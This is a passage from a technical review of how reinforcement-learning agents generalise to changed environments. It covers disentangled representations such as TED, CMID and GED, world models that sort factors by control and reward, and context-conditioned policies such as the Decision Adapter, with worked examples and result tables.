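If the agent has to jump over every obstacle in training, an encoder trained on policy similarity learns to drop obstacle colour. Disentanglement instead aims to keep colour in its own feature. An image's factors of variation are the underlying variables that generate it, such as an obstacle's colour and position and the height of the floor. A disentangled representation holds each factor in a separate feature or group of features.

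The case for disentanglement rests on two claims. When one factor takes an unfamiliar value, only its own feature changes, so the policy can still rely on the others. When a factor that never mattered starts to affect the best action, it is still in z, so the agent only has to learn how to respond to it. The designer does not need to know in advance which variables are nuisances, and separating the factors does not require a reward signal.

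### Separation and retention

Two encoders for the jumping task show what separating the factors adds. Let g be the gap to the obstacle and c its colour, 0 for red and 1 for green. The separated encoder outputs (g, c) and the mixed encoder outputs (g + c, c). The mixed encoder loses no information, since subtracting its second feature from its first gives g. If all obstacles in training are red, both encoders output (g, 0), and a policy that must jump at a gap of 5 learns to jump when the first feature is 5. If the agent must then clear a green obstacle, the separated encoder's first feature is still 5 at that gap, so the agent jumps on time. The mixed encoder's first feature is 6 there and only reaches 5 at a gap of 4, so the agent jumps one step late.

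If the agent must strike the green obstacle instead, it can adapt with either encoder, since both retain the colour. Separating colour from the other features matters when those features have to keep their meaning while colour changes.

As long as every training obstacle in the example is red, the two encoders produce identical outputs, so training neither favours the separated one nor teaches a network to represent colour at all. A factor has to vary during training before a method can give it a feature. Disentanglement can therefore prepare an agent for a variable becoming relevant if that variable varied during training without affecting the task, but it helps little if the variable was constant.

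Outside reinforcement learning, disentangled features generalise better in controlled tests. *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026) compares classifiers trained on disentangled features with classifiers trained on an entangled version of the same data. The disentangled features had a larger advantage in harder tests. In one test, classifiers trained on 100 examples with disentangled features scored 0.987, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An agent's task is usually harder, because it must learn its features while it learns to act.

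Keeping every factor may also have a cost. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bounds the difference between an agent's average return in its training levels and its return over all levels by

√( 2D² · I(Z; L) / |L| ),

where |L| is the number of training levels, D is the range of possible values, and I(Z; L) is how much the policy's features reveal about which level the agent is in. With 100 levels, features that identify the level exactly give a bound of about 0.30D, and features that reveal nothing about it give zero. A representation that neatly stores wall colour and floor height may identify the level very well. This is only an upper bound, so such an agent need not generalise badly, and the bound concerns only the features that the policy uses. An agent could still keep the other factors somewhere else.

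### The disentanglement score

Dunion and colleagues proposed the best-known disentanglement method for agents that learn while they act. They assume that an invertible function h turns the variables s into an image. Their encoder should approximate the inverse of h, with one factor per feature. They measure success with a score that Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017.

To compute the score, one picks a factor, say background colour, and generates pairs of observations that share its value while every other factor is random. Adding up the absolute differences between paired features over 32 pairs gives one list of numbers,

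z_diff = Σ |z(o) − z(o′)|.

In a disentangled representation, only the entry for background colour stays near zero. A linear classifier then predicts the shared factor from z_diff alone. Dunion and colleagues trained the classifier on 8,000 z_diff lists and tested it on 2,000 more. The score is its accuracy on the test lists, so the maximum is 1.0.

An encoder can score 1.0 without keeping every factor in its own feature. Suppose the factors are gap, floor height and colour, and an encoder stores the gap and the height but drops colour. When two observations share a gap, the gap feature does not differ, and when they share a height, the height feature does not differ. When they share a colour, both features differ, so the classifier can identify colour by elimination. The encoder scores 1.0 despite losing a variable that might matter later. The mixed encoder (g + c, c) also scores 1.0, because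 its second feature differs between paired observations when they share a gap but not when they share a colour.

Another family of measures, known as DCI, would detect the mixing. In *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (2025), "disentanglement" is 1 if each feature predicts only one factor, and "completeness" is 1 if only one feature predicts each factor. The mixed encoder scores below 1 on disentanglement because at least one of its features helps to predict both gap and colour. In the same work, more varied colours in training raised both measures for features learned in a shape task and lowered them for features learned in a colour task.

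The score is also hard to use in practice. Haket (2025) set out to use it in his master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Disentangling Latent Representations in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, but judged it unreliable for reinforcement learning. It depended heavily on how diverse the samples were, how many factors there were and how he labelled their values, and he could not reproduce the earlier scores from their published description.

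### DARLA and the impossibility result

The first prominent attempt to bring disentanglement into reinforcement learning was DARLA, the DisentAngled Representation Learning Agent, which Higgins and colleagues published in 2017. As the overview *Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* describes it, DARLA first "learns to see" and then "learns to act". In the seeing stage it trains a β-VAE, a network that compresses an image into features and reconstructs the image from them. The loss is

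reconstruction error + β · KL( q(z | o) ‖ N(0, I) ),

where q(z | o) is the encoder's distribution over features for the image o, N(0, I) is a normal distribution with independent entries, and KL measures how far apart the two are. A larger β pushes harder towards independent features, at the expense of the reconstruction. In the acting stage, a standard agent learns a policy on those features.

The β-VAE needs independent image samples, but successive frames of a game are far from independent. DARLA therefore used a pre-trained or hand-coded policy to collect suitable images in advance. Haket credits DARLA with zero-shot transfer to environments that looked different, but notes that the policy could still overfit to details of the training environment.

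In 2019 Locatello and colleagues proved that independent samples alone cannot identify the true factors. A simple case shows why. Suppose that position p and colour c are independent and that both follow a standard normal distribution. Define

u = (p + c)/√2 and v = (p − c)/√2.

Then u and v are also independent and normally distributed. Images generated from u and v can have exactly the same distribution as images generated from p and c. An encoder that outputs (u, v) therefore satisfies the independence constraint just as well as one that outputs (p, c), and no number of images is enough to determine which is right. But a new colour changes both u and v, so the (u, v) encoder has none of the advantages of separation.

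Choosing between the two pairs of features requires other information. In image recognition, researchers have used labels, or pairs of images known to share a factor. An exploring agent has neither, but it sees frames in order. Suppose colour stays fixed within an episode, so its correlation from one frame to the next is 1, while the correlation for position is 0.6. The correlation between u in one frame and v in the next is then (0.6 − 1)/2 = −0.2. So u helps to predict the next v, whereas position never helps to predict colour. Frame order doesn't help to distinguish the pairs if both factors have the same correlation over time.

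### Temporal Disentanglement

Temporal Disentanglement (TED), the method of Dunion and colleagues, uses this clue by adding a second training task to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. In this task, a classifier has to recognise whether two observations were consecutive. In each update, the agent draws a batch of consecutive observations from several episodes and forms three kinds of pair.

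| Pair | Second observation | Factors that can give the pair away |
|---|---|---|
| Consecutive | The next one in the same episode | None |
| Different episodes | One from another episode | Those fixed for an episode, such as colours |
| Same episode | Another one from the same episode, but not the next | Those that change during it, such as positions |

The encoder turns the first observation of each pair into features z, and a slowly updated copy of the encoder turns the second into z′. The classifier then computes

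y = c + Σᵢ [ |kᵢzᵢ + k′ᵢz′ᵢ + bᵢ| − (mᵢzᵢ + nᵢ)² ].

Here zᵢ and z′ᵢ are the i-th features of the two observations, and c, kᵢ, k′ᵢ, bᵢ, mᵢ and nᵢ are learned numbers. The squared term roughly accounts for how common the value zᵢ is in general. If one feature encodes colour as −1 or +1, and kᵢ = k′ᵢ = 1 and bᵢ = 0, the first term is 2 when the colours match and 0 when they differ, which is enough to identify many pairs from different episodes.

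The sum handles each feature separately and never combines one feature with another. If colour were spread over several features, each mixed with position, the classifier could not put the pieces together to check for a match. Its errors therefore train the encoder to put colour in one place. The loss is

L = −α [ 2l·log σ(y) + (1 − l)·log(1 − σ(y)) ],

where l is 1 for consecutive pairs and 0 for the others, and σ turns y into a probability. (The printed formula has a minus sign between the two terms, which would reward mistakes on the non-consecutive pairs and is presumably a slip.) The factor 2 makes up for there being two non-consecutive pairs for every consecutive one. The constant α sets the weight of this task relative to the reinforcement learning loss and has to be tuned. Dunion and colleagues used values between 0.25 and 200. Once training ends, the agent no longer needs the classifier.

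No theorem guarantees that this procedure finds the true factors. Hyvärinen and Morioka proved in 2016 that one can recover factors whose behaviour shifts over time, and in 2017 those whose behaviour is stable. A learning agent's data contains both kinds, since colours follow a fixed distribution while the agent's movements change as it improves. Dunion and colleagues call the combined case an open problem.

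### New colours and new levels

In the colour tests, Dunion and colleagues trained agents on simulated robot tasks with colours from a narrow range, then switched to unseen colours and continued training. They added TED to two algorithms, SVEA and RAD (a form of soft actor-critic that trains on randomly cropped images), and ran each agent five times.

On many tasks, returns held up when the colours changed. On others they fell, then recovered faster than with the competing methods, some of which had done equally well in training but never recovered. Dunion and colleagues attribute the drops to the policy, which may give some weight to the colour features even though it doesn't need them. They also trained agents on the old and new colours together. Without having seen the new colours, TED with RAD earned higher returns than those agents on many tasks, and TED with SVEA earned similar returns.

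To change relevant variables too, they used Procgen, a collection of games that generates new layouts, objects and backgrounds for each level. The agents trained on 100 hard levels of *coinrun* and *jumper* with PPO, a standard policy-learning algorithm, and then moved to 100 unseen hard levels. The table shows how well the agents performed immediately after the move and, separately, how much performance they regained later.

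| Change | Without further training | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| New colours, robot tasks | No drop on many tasks, a drop on others | Faster recovery than other methods |
| New levels, *jumper* | Better than PPO alone | Close to training performance, unlike PPO alone |
| New levels, *coinrun* | No clear advantage reported | Close to training performance, unlike PPO alone |

Most of the evidence on relevant variables concerns adaptation. The TED paper's abstract gives goal positions as an example of relevant variables whose unseen values TED can handle, but no experiment in the main text or the appendix changes goal positions alone. One robot task involves reaching for a target, but its test changes only the colours. The Procgen levels change many things at once, and in *coinrun* the coin is always at the far right.

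Dunion and colleagues could not compute disentanglement scores on Procgen either, because the games do not allow them to fix one factor while varying the rest. TED improved the agents, but no measurement shows that it disentangled their features. For the robot tasks they do give scores, taken just before the switch to new colours:

| Method | Cartpole | Finger spin | Reach | Cartpole, SVEA encoder | Walker, SVEA encoder | Reach, SVEA encoder |
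|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base algorithm with TED | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Base algorithm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Base algorithm, both colour sets | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| CURL | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| DrQ | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Deep Bisimulation for Control | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.34 |

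TED raised the base algorithm's disentanglement score every time, by 0.07 to 0.23. But on cartpole with the SVEA encoder, CURL scored 0.92 and DrQ 0.86, against 0.64 for TED, and CURL also scored highest on finger spin. Dunion and colleagues nevertheless report that TED recovered faster, so either the score measures disentanglement poorly or something else in TED accounts for part of the recovery.

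The ablations, all on cartpole with RAD, suggest that both parts of the method contribute. When Dunion and colleagues replaced the feature-by-feature classifier with an ordinary linear one, the agents still generalised better than with RAD alone, but not as well as with full TED. Learning to recognise consecutive frames is therefore useful even without the structure that encourages disentanglement. Dropping either kind of non-consecutive pair also reduced the benefit. An α of 100 worked best and 200 still worked well, but 50 gave too little weight to disentanglement.

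### Correlated factors

TED assumes that the factors vary independently, but in training data they are often correlated. Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car trained where aggressive drivers tend to have green cars. Learning also creates correlations, because an agent's position becomes correlated with the goal's as the agent gets better at reaching it.

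Independence is the wrong target when the factors themselves are correlated. In their experiments, a simulated robot comes in two builds, A and B, which need different policies. Build A is blue in 95% of training episodes and green in 5%, and build B is the reverse. Colour thus supplies about 0.71 of the 1 bit needed to identify the build. If an encoder stores build in one feature and colour in another, the two features share 0.71 bits, and an objective that rewards independence penalises the encoder. It would give a better score to an encoder with one feature for colour and another for whether the colour is the usual one for that build, because those two are independent. A policy that used the colour feature to identify the build would be right in 95% of training episodes, but in only 5% of episodes once the correlation reversed.

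Conditional Mutual Information for Disentanglement (CMID) imposes a weaker condition. Each feature must be independent of the others once its own past and the agent's past actions are known:

I( zⁿ ; z⁻ⁿ | past of zⁿ, past actions ) = 0,

where zⁿ is the n-th feature and z⁻ⁿ is all the others. If earlier frames have already revealed the build, colour has nothing to add. The actions belong in the condition because one action can affect several factors at once. Conditioning on actions alone would create new correlations, though. Suppose a driver brakes for red lights and for pedestrians. Once we know that the driver braked, learning that the light was green makes a pedestrian more likely.

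In practice, CMID conditions only on the previous frame and action. For each feature, the algorithm looks for five observations in the batch with similar previous values of that feature and similar previous actions, then shuffles the remaining features among them. A second network learns to tell real combinations from shuffled ones, while the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable. This procedure lengthened training by 67% on average.

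A feature that stays constant throughout an episode is determined by its own last value, so it meets the condition even if it mixes several factors. Build and colour both stay constant, so the condition cannot separate them by itself, though it can penalise a feature that mixes colour with something that changes, such as the angle of a pole.

The table shows returns immediately after the correlation reversed, averaged over five runs. All the agents except CURL and DrQ use SVEA as their base.

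| Method | Cartpole | Walker | Finger spin | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMID | 746 | 794 | 940 | 826 |
| SVEA alone | 233 | 461 | 634 | 686 |
| TED | 577 | 543 | 755 | 624 |
| CURL | 262 | 286 | 386 | 306 |
| DrQ | 201 | 417 | 843 | 532 |

CMID also came first on every task when the test removed the correlation instead of reversing it. Dunion and colleagues report that CMID improved on SVEA by an average of 77% across both tests. Without Cartpole, the average is about 43%. TED beat SVEA on three of the four tasks when the correlation was reversed, so a method that assumes independence can still help when the assumption fails.

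These results are zero-shot, but the shift is milder than it looks because all four combinations of build and colour occurred in training. Two of them were rare, and the test made them common. CMID agents also got more reward than the others during training, so they had part of their lead before the switch. In a separate cartpole test with 216 unseen colours, the average return was 692 with CMID and 220 with SVEA. Colour never starts to determine the best action in either TED's or CMID's experiments, so they don't test the claim that disentangled factors are ready for use when they become relevant.

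The evidence on why CMID works is mixed. A version without the conditioning did worse, as the theory predicts. But a version that received the true state variables during training also did worse, which Dunion and colleagues attribute to the extra classifiers it had to train. Standard disentanglement scores do not apply to correlated factors, so the researchers examined which pixels influenced each feature. CMID had features devoted to the length of the pole, which distinguishes the two cartpole builds, while SVEA's features each responded to many parts of the image.

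### Generalized Disentanglement

Haket tested TED in a wider range of settings, together with his own extension, Generalized Disentanglement (GED). GED replaces the fixed formula for each feature with a small neural network ψᵢ, so that the classifier computes

y = Σᵢ ψᵢ(zᵢ, z′ᵢ, u),

where u is optional extra information, such as the time step or the last action. It also lets the designer use only one kind of non-consecutive pair.

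On three robot tasks, Haket changed the colours between episodes, abruptly within an episode, or gradually within an episode. RAD alone often failed to learn when colours changed within an episode, while TED and GED usually learned the task. TED and GED varied in how well they generalised to new colours. GED was consistently robust on finger spin, but on cartpole both methods performed worse when the colours switched and needed further training.

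Haket also compared the agents' action values for identical states shown in old and new colours. When colours stayed fixed within an episode, the average difference on cartpole was 47.5 for RAD, 10.6 for TED and 15.9 for GED, so disentangling made the values less sensitive to colour. In a two-dimensional map of GED's features, the same states in different colours largely overlapped, and Haket concludes that the representation had become relatively invariant to colour. Such invariance helps an agent ignore a distractor, but it seems to conflict with the argument for disentanglement, which requires the encoder to keep colour. We can't tell from the map whether GED's encoder kept it, because a single colour feature among 50 might hardly affect the map.

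The results on relevant variables are worse. In a car-racing game where the track's friction changed during each episode, plain PPO clearly beat TED and every version of GED on both training and new tracks. Haket warns against generalising from one environment. The images do not show friction directly, so the agents had to infer it from how the car moved, whereas a context-conditioned policy could receive it as an input.

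Haket's Procgen results also differ from those of Dunion and colleagues. On *coinrun*, plain PPO learned fastest and showed no noticeable drop on new levels, while TED lagged behind in training. On *leaper*, a game about crossing roads and a river, PPO overfitted and GED did better. Haket used easy levels and Dunion and colleagues used hard ones, so this is not an exact replication, but he reports that he tried to match their algorithms, settings and tuning. He suspects that TED's simple classifier starts from poor initial values and has too few parameters when training offers little variety.

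### World models sorted by control and reward

A less ambitious approach sorts the factors into a few groups instead of separating all of them. It is common in world models, networks that predict how the environment will respond to possible actions so that an agent can plan. The usual groups depend on whether the agent controls a factor and whether the factor affects the reward. For a self-driving car they might look like this:

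| | Affects the reward | Does not affect the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent controls it | The car's speed | The volume of the radio |
| Agent does not control it | The colour of a traffic light | The clouds |

*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier work. Denoised MDPs (2022) sort information into these four groups and keep only what the agent controls and what also affects the reward, which would leave out the traffic light. IFactor (2023) keeps the groups separate but lets them influence one another, and its theory shows that an agent needs every factor that affects the reward, including those it cannot control. IFactor's identifiability proof covers whole groups, not the individual factors inside them.

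CausalDreamer adds this structure to a world model that has already been trained on 200 tasks. A frozen encoder compresses each video frame, and four small networks recode the result into the four groups. Only the two "controllable" networks receive the agent's action, and a reward predictor reads only the two "reward-relevant" groups. The four groups together must also reconstruct the original code:

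loss = reconstruction error + 0.1 × reward prediction error.

Jha and colleagues then retrained the world model to predict the recoded frames and planned with it. In the table, random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1.

| Tasks | Original model | CausalDreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Ten training tasks | 0.175 | 0.199 |
| Two with a new background | 0.088 | 0.246 |
| One with a new object | 0.005 | 0.222 |
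| Three with a new maze layout | 0.432 | 0.377 |
| Four new environments | 0.028 | −0.055 |

A control model with the same amount of retraining but no groups scored 0.167 on the training tasks, so extra training alone does not explain the improvement. The gain is clearest when the background, a nuisance variable, changes. CausalDreamer does worse on all three tasks when the maze layout changes, which also changes the correct route. Jha and colleagues ran 20 episodes per task and no significance tests, and both models plan far below expert level.

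They also measured which groups change when the background changes. In the two tasks they examined, 79% and 74% of the resulting change fell into the reward-irrelevant groups, compared with 44% and 46% in the corresponding parts of the original code, so the separation was better than in the original code but still incomplete. They did not test whether information that affects the reward stays in the reward-relevant groups, and the loss does not penalise it for appearing elsewhere.

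The labels "relevant" and "irrelevant" come from the training rewards, so a colour that starts to matter later would begin in the wrong group. Denoised MDPs would have discarded the colour, but here it would still be available, because the four groups must together retain it to keep the reconstruction error low, and the planner's reward predictor takes all four as input.

Two other methods from 2026 sort features only by whether the agent controls them. *CF-JEPA* plans towards a goal image using only the controllable part of its features. It assumes that everything else evolves separately and does not affect that part. A moving obstacle breaks this assumption, because the agent does not control it but can collide with it.

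Li, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Dueling World Models*, leave the world model as it is and subtract from each prediction the average prediction over all actions:

f(z, a) − average of f(z, a′) over the actions a′.

If a traffic light is about to turn green whether the car brakes or accelerates, its colour cancels out in the subtraction. The method needs no reward and works on already trained models, but it does not cancel distractors whose motion follows the agent's actions. The subtraction happens only when the planner reads the prediction, so the light's colour stays in the model, and a later task that depends on it can use the full prediction.

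## Context-conditioned policies: acting differently when the environment changes

An encoder cannot supply a variable that the image does not contain, such as the track's friction in Haket's car-racing game, however well it separates the image's contents. A driver who should brake earlier on a slippery track has to be told about the friction or infer it from how the car responds. A context-conditioned policy π(a | s, c) receives the context c, or an estimate of it, along with the state, while a context-blind policy π(a | s) receives only the state and so acts the same way in a given state whatever the context.

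### The price of not knowing

Suppose an agent in state s chooses a number a and pays a cost of (s + c·a)². The context c is +1 or −1 with equal probability, depending on whether a motor runs forwards or backwards. An agent that sees c chooses a = −c·s and pays nothing. An agent that cannot see c pays, on average,

½(s + a)² + ½(s − a)² = s² + a².

This is smallest at a = 0, where it equals s², so the best context-blind policy leaves the motor off. Choosing a at random does not help, because it adds the average of a² to s².

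Now let c be 0.8 or 1.2, for a motor that is slightly weak or slightly strong. For any distribution of c, the best context-blind action is −s·E[c]/E[c²], and its average cost is

s² · Var(c)/E[c²].

For the weak and strong motors this is (0.04/1.04)s², or about 4% of s². One action is nearly right for both, so the agent loses little by not knowing which motor it has.

Domain randomisation trains a single policy across many contexts, which leads it towards the best compromise between them. That compromise works well for the weak and strong motors, but when the motor may be reversed, the best compromise is to do nothing, and sampling more forward and backward motors will not improve it.

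*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) calls the two cases overlapping and non-overlapping contexts. Contexts overlap if context-blind policies can come arbitrarily close to the best return in all of them at once, and do not overlap if every context-blind policy falls short by at least some fixed amount in at least one context. Taken literally, this means that even the weak and strong motors do not overlap, because no single action brings the larger of their two costs below 0.04s². Benad and colleagues call the definition conceptual, and in practice they label tasks partly by how well strong context-blind agents perform. Overlap is better treated as a matter of degree, which the ratio Var(c)/E[c²] measures in the motor example.

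The argument also applies only to policies without memory. A policy with memory can infer which way the motor runs from the results of its earlier actions. Domain randomisation determines only which contexts the agent trains in, so the same randomised training can produce a policy that fails or one that succeeds, depending on whether the agent has memory.

### Distant goals and overlapping goals

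Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies*, prove a similar result for an agent that has to reach a goal whose location is the context. The agent earns 1 on arrival and the episode ends. If it starts equally far from N possible goals and cannot see which one is active, it has to visit them in turn. When the closest two are d steps apart, its average value is at most a fraction

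(1 − γᴺᵈ) / (N·(1 − γᵈ))

of what an agent that sees the goal would get. With four goals at least 100 steps apart and γ = 0.99, that is 39%, and it falls towards 1/N as the goals move further apart. If the goals are large enough to overlap, the agent can head for a point that lies inside all of them. It then keeps at least γ^τ of the value, where τ is the number of steps needed to cover a goal's radius. For τ = 10 that is 90%, however many goals there are.

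Moving the goal changes the reward, whereas Beukman and colleagues mainly study changes in dynamics, but in this problem the two are equivalent. Rotating the effect of every action with the goal fixed is the same as rotating the goal with the actions fixed. In two dimensions, a half-turn reverses the effect of every action, as the reversed motor does.

Their experiments show both cases in a single environment, where the agent has to keep a number x near zero and x changes at the rate c·a. When the agent trained with c at 1 and 5 and was tested on values from 0 to 10, a context-blind policy did only slightly worse than one that was given c. When training also included −1 and −5 and the test range was −10 to 10, the context-blind policy failed completely.

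Context can also speed up learning where it is not strictly necessary. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and Beukman and colleagues varied the pole's length. The context-blind agent eventually did about as well as the others, but it needed more than 600,000 training steps to pass an average reward of 400 out of 500. Three of the four context-conditioned agents got there in under 100,000. Beukman and colleagues suggest that experience from different pole lengths interferes when the agent cannot tell the lengths apart.

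### The Decision Adapter

The usual way to condition a policy is concatenation, which appends c to the state and feeds both into the same network. An alternative called cGate, from Benjamins and colleagues, computes one list of features from the state and another from the context, then multiplies them entry by entry. The Decision Adapter, which Beukman and colleagues propose, lets the context change the network itself. Between two layers of the policy network they insert a small network A, the adapter. A second network H, called a hypernetwork, takes the context as input and outputs the adapter's weights:

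θ = H(c), x ← x + A(x; θ).

Here x is the list of features computed so far from the state, and the next layer receives the updated x. The adapter compresses 256 features to 32 and expands them back to 256, which takes about 16,000 weights, compared with about 65,000 for a full layer. A one-layer adapter can reproduce cGate exactly, so the general design is at least as expressive as cGate.

Beukman and colleagues trained all the designs with soft actor-critic and roughly equal numbers of parameters, over 16 runs. In the task with x, they trained at c = −5, −1, 1 and 5 and tested at 201 values from −10 to 10. The Decision Adapter averaged about 190 out of a possible 200. Most of the context-conditioned agents did well at the training values, and the Decision Adapter's advantage came from values outside the training range. In a harder version with a second coefficient, it averaged about 160,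 and for the most extreme values of one coefficient it earned 50 to 150 more than concatenation. An adapter of the same shape that received the context directly, without a hypernetwork, performed much worse, which is good evidence that generating the weights matters, and not merely adding a layer.

### Irrelevant context variables

A designer has to decide which variables count as context, and a cautious one will include some that do not matter. Beukman and colleagues tested the effect of such variables in CartPole by adding inputs that did not affect the cart or the pole. These inputs were always 1 in training and 0 in the test. Without them, concatenation, cGate and the Decision Adapter all came close to the maximum reward. Adding one made little difference. With more, the rewards for concatenation and cGate fell sharply, while a Decision Adapter with 100 extra inputs still did much better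 than concatenation with 20. The same pattern appeared in the task with x and in Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose mass varied.

A rough calculation shows why concatenation is so fragile here. The first layer of a network adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, the bias. An input that is always 1 acts as another bias, so training adjusts its weight by the same amount. If training raises the bias by 0.01, 100 such inputs together raise the sum by another 1. When the inputs drop to 0, that contribution disappears and the later layers receive values that never occurred in training. Training doesn't discourage the network from depending on these inputs, because the dependence does no harm while they stay at 1.

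Most of the harm from the extra inputs comes from the shift in their distribution between training and testing. When Beukman and colleagues drew them from the same random distribution in both, the differences between the designs were generally smaller. However, in CartPole with 100 extra inputs that averaged zero, concatenation and cGate still did much worse than without them, and some runs of the Decision Adapter also failed.

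The problem that context was meant to solve recurs with the context variables themselves, because the policy has to respond to some and ignore others, and training may not show which are which. In CartPole, the context also contained gravity, the masses of the cart and pole, and the strength of the motor, none of which varied. Beukman and colleagues divided each context variable by its largest training value, so gravity reached the network as a constant 1, just like a distractor. An agent that has correctly learned to ignore changes in the distractors has no evidence that it should treat a change in gravity differently, though ignoring gravity could be a mistake.

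The context the agent receives may also be inaccurate. When Beukman and colleagues added noise to it during CartPole tests, the Decision Adapter outperformed the context-blind agent until the noise had a standard deviation equivalent to about 3 metres of pole length. The longest training pole was 6 metres. But context errors do less harm in CartPole because its contexts overlap. In the reversed-motor example, an agent with the wrong c chooses a = c·s and receives a penalty of (2s)² = 4s², four times the penalty for leaving the motor off.

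### Extrapolating from a single context

Even a policy that receives the right context needs to know how to act on values it has not met. Chapman and colleagues address this with the context-enhanced Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation defines the value of an action as its reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The enhanced version replaces the unknown rewards and transitions of a new context c with linear estimates made from the training context c₀. If the next state is f(s, a, c), the estimate is

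s′ ≈ f(s, a, c₀) + (∂f/∂c)·(c − c₀),

and the reward estimate has a similar form. In practice, the algorithm takes each stored transition, computes what it would have looked like in nearby contexts, and trains the policy on these artificial copies as well.

For smooth rewards and dynamics, the error in the action values is at most proportional to the square of c − c₀. Chapman and colleagues also prove that if this error is below δ for every policy of bounded steepness, then a policy within ε of the best under the estimated equation is within 2δ + 2ε of the best under the true one. The proof of the first result requires a small discount factor γ. If the motor moves the agent from s to s + c·a, γ must be below 1/(1 + L), where L is how steeply the policy can change with the state and the context. The right policy for a forward motor, a = −s, has a steepness of 1 in the state, so γ must be below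 0.5. Most of these experiments use 0.99, where the method may still work but the theorem does not guarantee it.

The same motor shows how far the extrapolation reaches. Suppose the agent trains at c₀ = 1 and the reward is minus the cost. For a context c = 1 + Δ, the estimated reward is

−s² − 2(1 + Δ)sa − (1 + 2Δ)a²,

whereas the true one has (1 + Δ)² in the last term. If Δ is 0.1, the estimate leads the agent to choose a ≈ −0.917s and pay about 0.00007s². Had it acted as it did in training, it would have paid 0.01s². For the reversed motor, Δ is −2 and the last term becomes +3a², so the estimated reward grows without limit as the action gets larger. The estimate of the next state, s − a, is exactly right even then, but the reward is too far from linear.

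### Inferring the context from experience

The agent often has to infer the context because nobody measures it. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Röder, Benad and colleagues, 2025) adds a context encoder to DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains on that model's predictions. The encoder reads the last K steps of observations and actions and outputs an estimate z of the context. A second network must predict the next observation from the current observation, the action and z. The same observation and action can lead to different next observations under different gravity, so z has to carry information about gravity for the predictions to be accurate. DreamerV3 already has a memory that could hold this information, but that memory also has to hold everything else the agent is tracking.

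Röder and colleagues prove that an encoder can capture a fraction 1 − δ of the context's entropy h(c) from short windows. It needs on the order of 1/δ² windows, each with a length on the order of log(1/δ)/λ, where λ is how quickly distant observations become independent. Going from δ = 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the length of the windows but multiplies their number by 100. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because h(c) is a differential entropy, which depends on the units. For a parameter spread evenly over an interval of length 1, h(c) is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. Röder and colleagues report gains over context-blind baselines of 96.4% in the best case. In tests outside the training range, their agents often beat agents that received the true context.

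The theorem assumes that the agent explores enough for different contexts to produce distinguishable trajectories. This may fail early in an episode because, as Röder and colleagues note, the first actions may not disturb the environment enough to reveal anything. The reversed motor is an extreme case because the best context-blind action, a = 0, gives the same result whichever way the motor runs, so an agent that always chooses it never learns the direction. If the agent can observe the effect of its actions without error, any nonzero action reveals c. Over ten steps that all start from the same s, this agent's total penalty is s² + a², all from the first step, while the context-blind agent's is 10s².

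Measurement error raises the cost of the early steps. Suppose the agent observes c·a with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. It can identify the motor's direction correctly 84% of the time from one action of size σ, and about 98% of the time from one of size 2σ. Four actions of size σ also give 98% accuracy and add the same 4σ² to the total cost, but the agent incurs the basic cost s² four times instead of once.

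Acting on a guess too early can be worse than not guessing. If the agent is right with probability p but acts as if it were certain, its average loss is 4(1 − p)s², which is lower than the loss from leaving the motor off only if p is above 75%. Multiplying its action by 2p − 1 reduces the average loss to 4p(1 − p)s². At p = 90%, this lowers the loss from 0.40s² to 0.36s². For the weak and strong motors, where the contexts nearly overlap, the loss is at most 0.25s² even when the agent acts confidently on a wrong guess.

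An agent can infer the context only if the context affects what it observes before it has to act on it. The jumping agent cannot learn the context from its first green obstacle in time, because touching the obstacle ends the episode. The encoder of Röder and colleagues would not help in any case, because it receives observations and actions but not rewards. If only the reward has changed, the encoder's input stays the same.

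### Shared hypernetworks and reversed controls

Benad and colleagues, whose group overlaps with that of Röder and colleagues, built a benchmark in which a wrong inference about the context badly hurts performance. Nearly all of its environments have two context variables. In some, one variable reverses the effect of every action or swaps two controls. In others, only physical quantities such as gravity or friction vary.

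The method combines context inference with adapters. An encoder turns a window of recent transitions into eight numbers, and a hypernetwork turns these into the weights of an adapter. The dynamics model, the policy and the action-value network all use the same adapter weights. The encoder and the hypernetwork learn only from errors in predicting the next state, not from the reward.

The table gives average scores, scaled so that 1 is the upper reference return for each environment. Each score covers 20 training contexts, 20 new ones within the training range and 20 outside it, over ten runs.

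| Method | How it gets the context | Overlapping | Non-overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation, no memory | It does not | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Amago, an agent with recurrent memory | Infers it through reinforcement learning | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Concatenation | Receives the true context | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Decision Adapter | Receives the true context | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Concatenation of an inferred context | Infers it by predicting dynamics | 0.71 | 0.72 |
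| Shared hypernetwork | Infers it by predicting dynamics | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Domain randomisation performs as well as concatenation where contexts overlap and much worse where they do not, as the theory predicts. The overlap labels depend partly on how context-blind agents performed, so some of that gap results from the labelling, but a policy without memory would struggle with reversed controls under any labelling. In one walking task, domain randomisation was enough, and Benad and colleagues suggest that context can sometimes hinder the agent.

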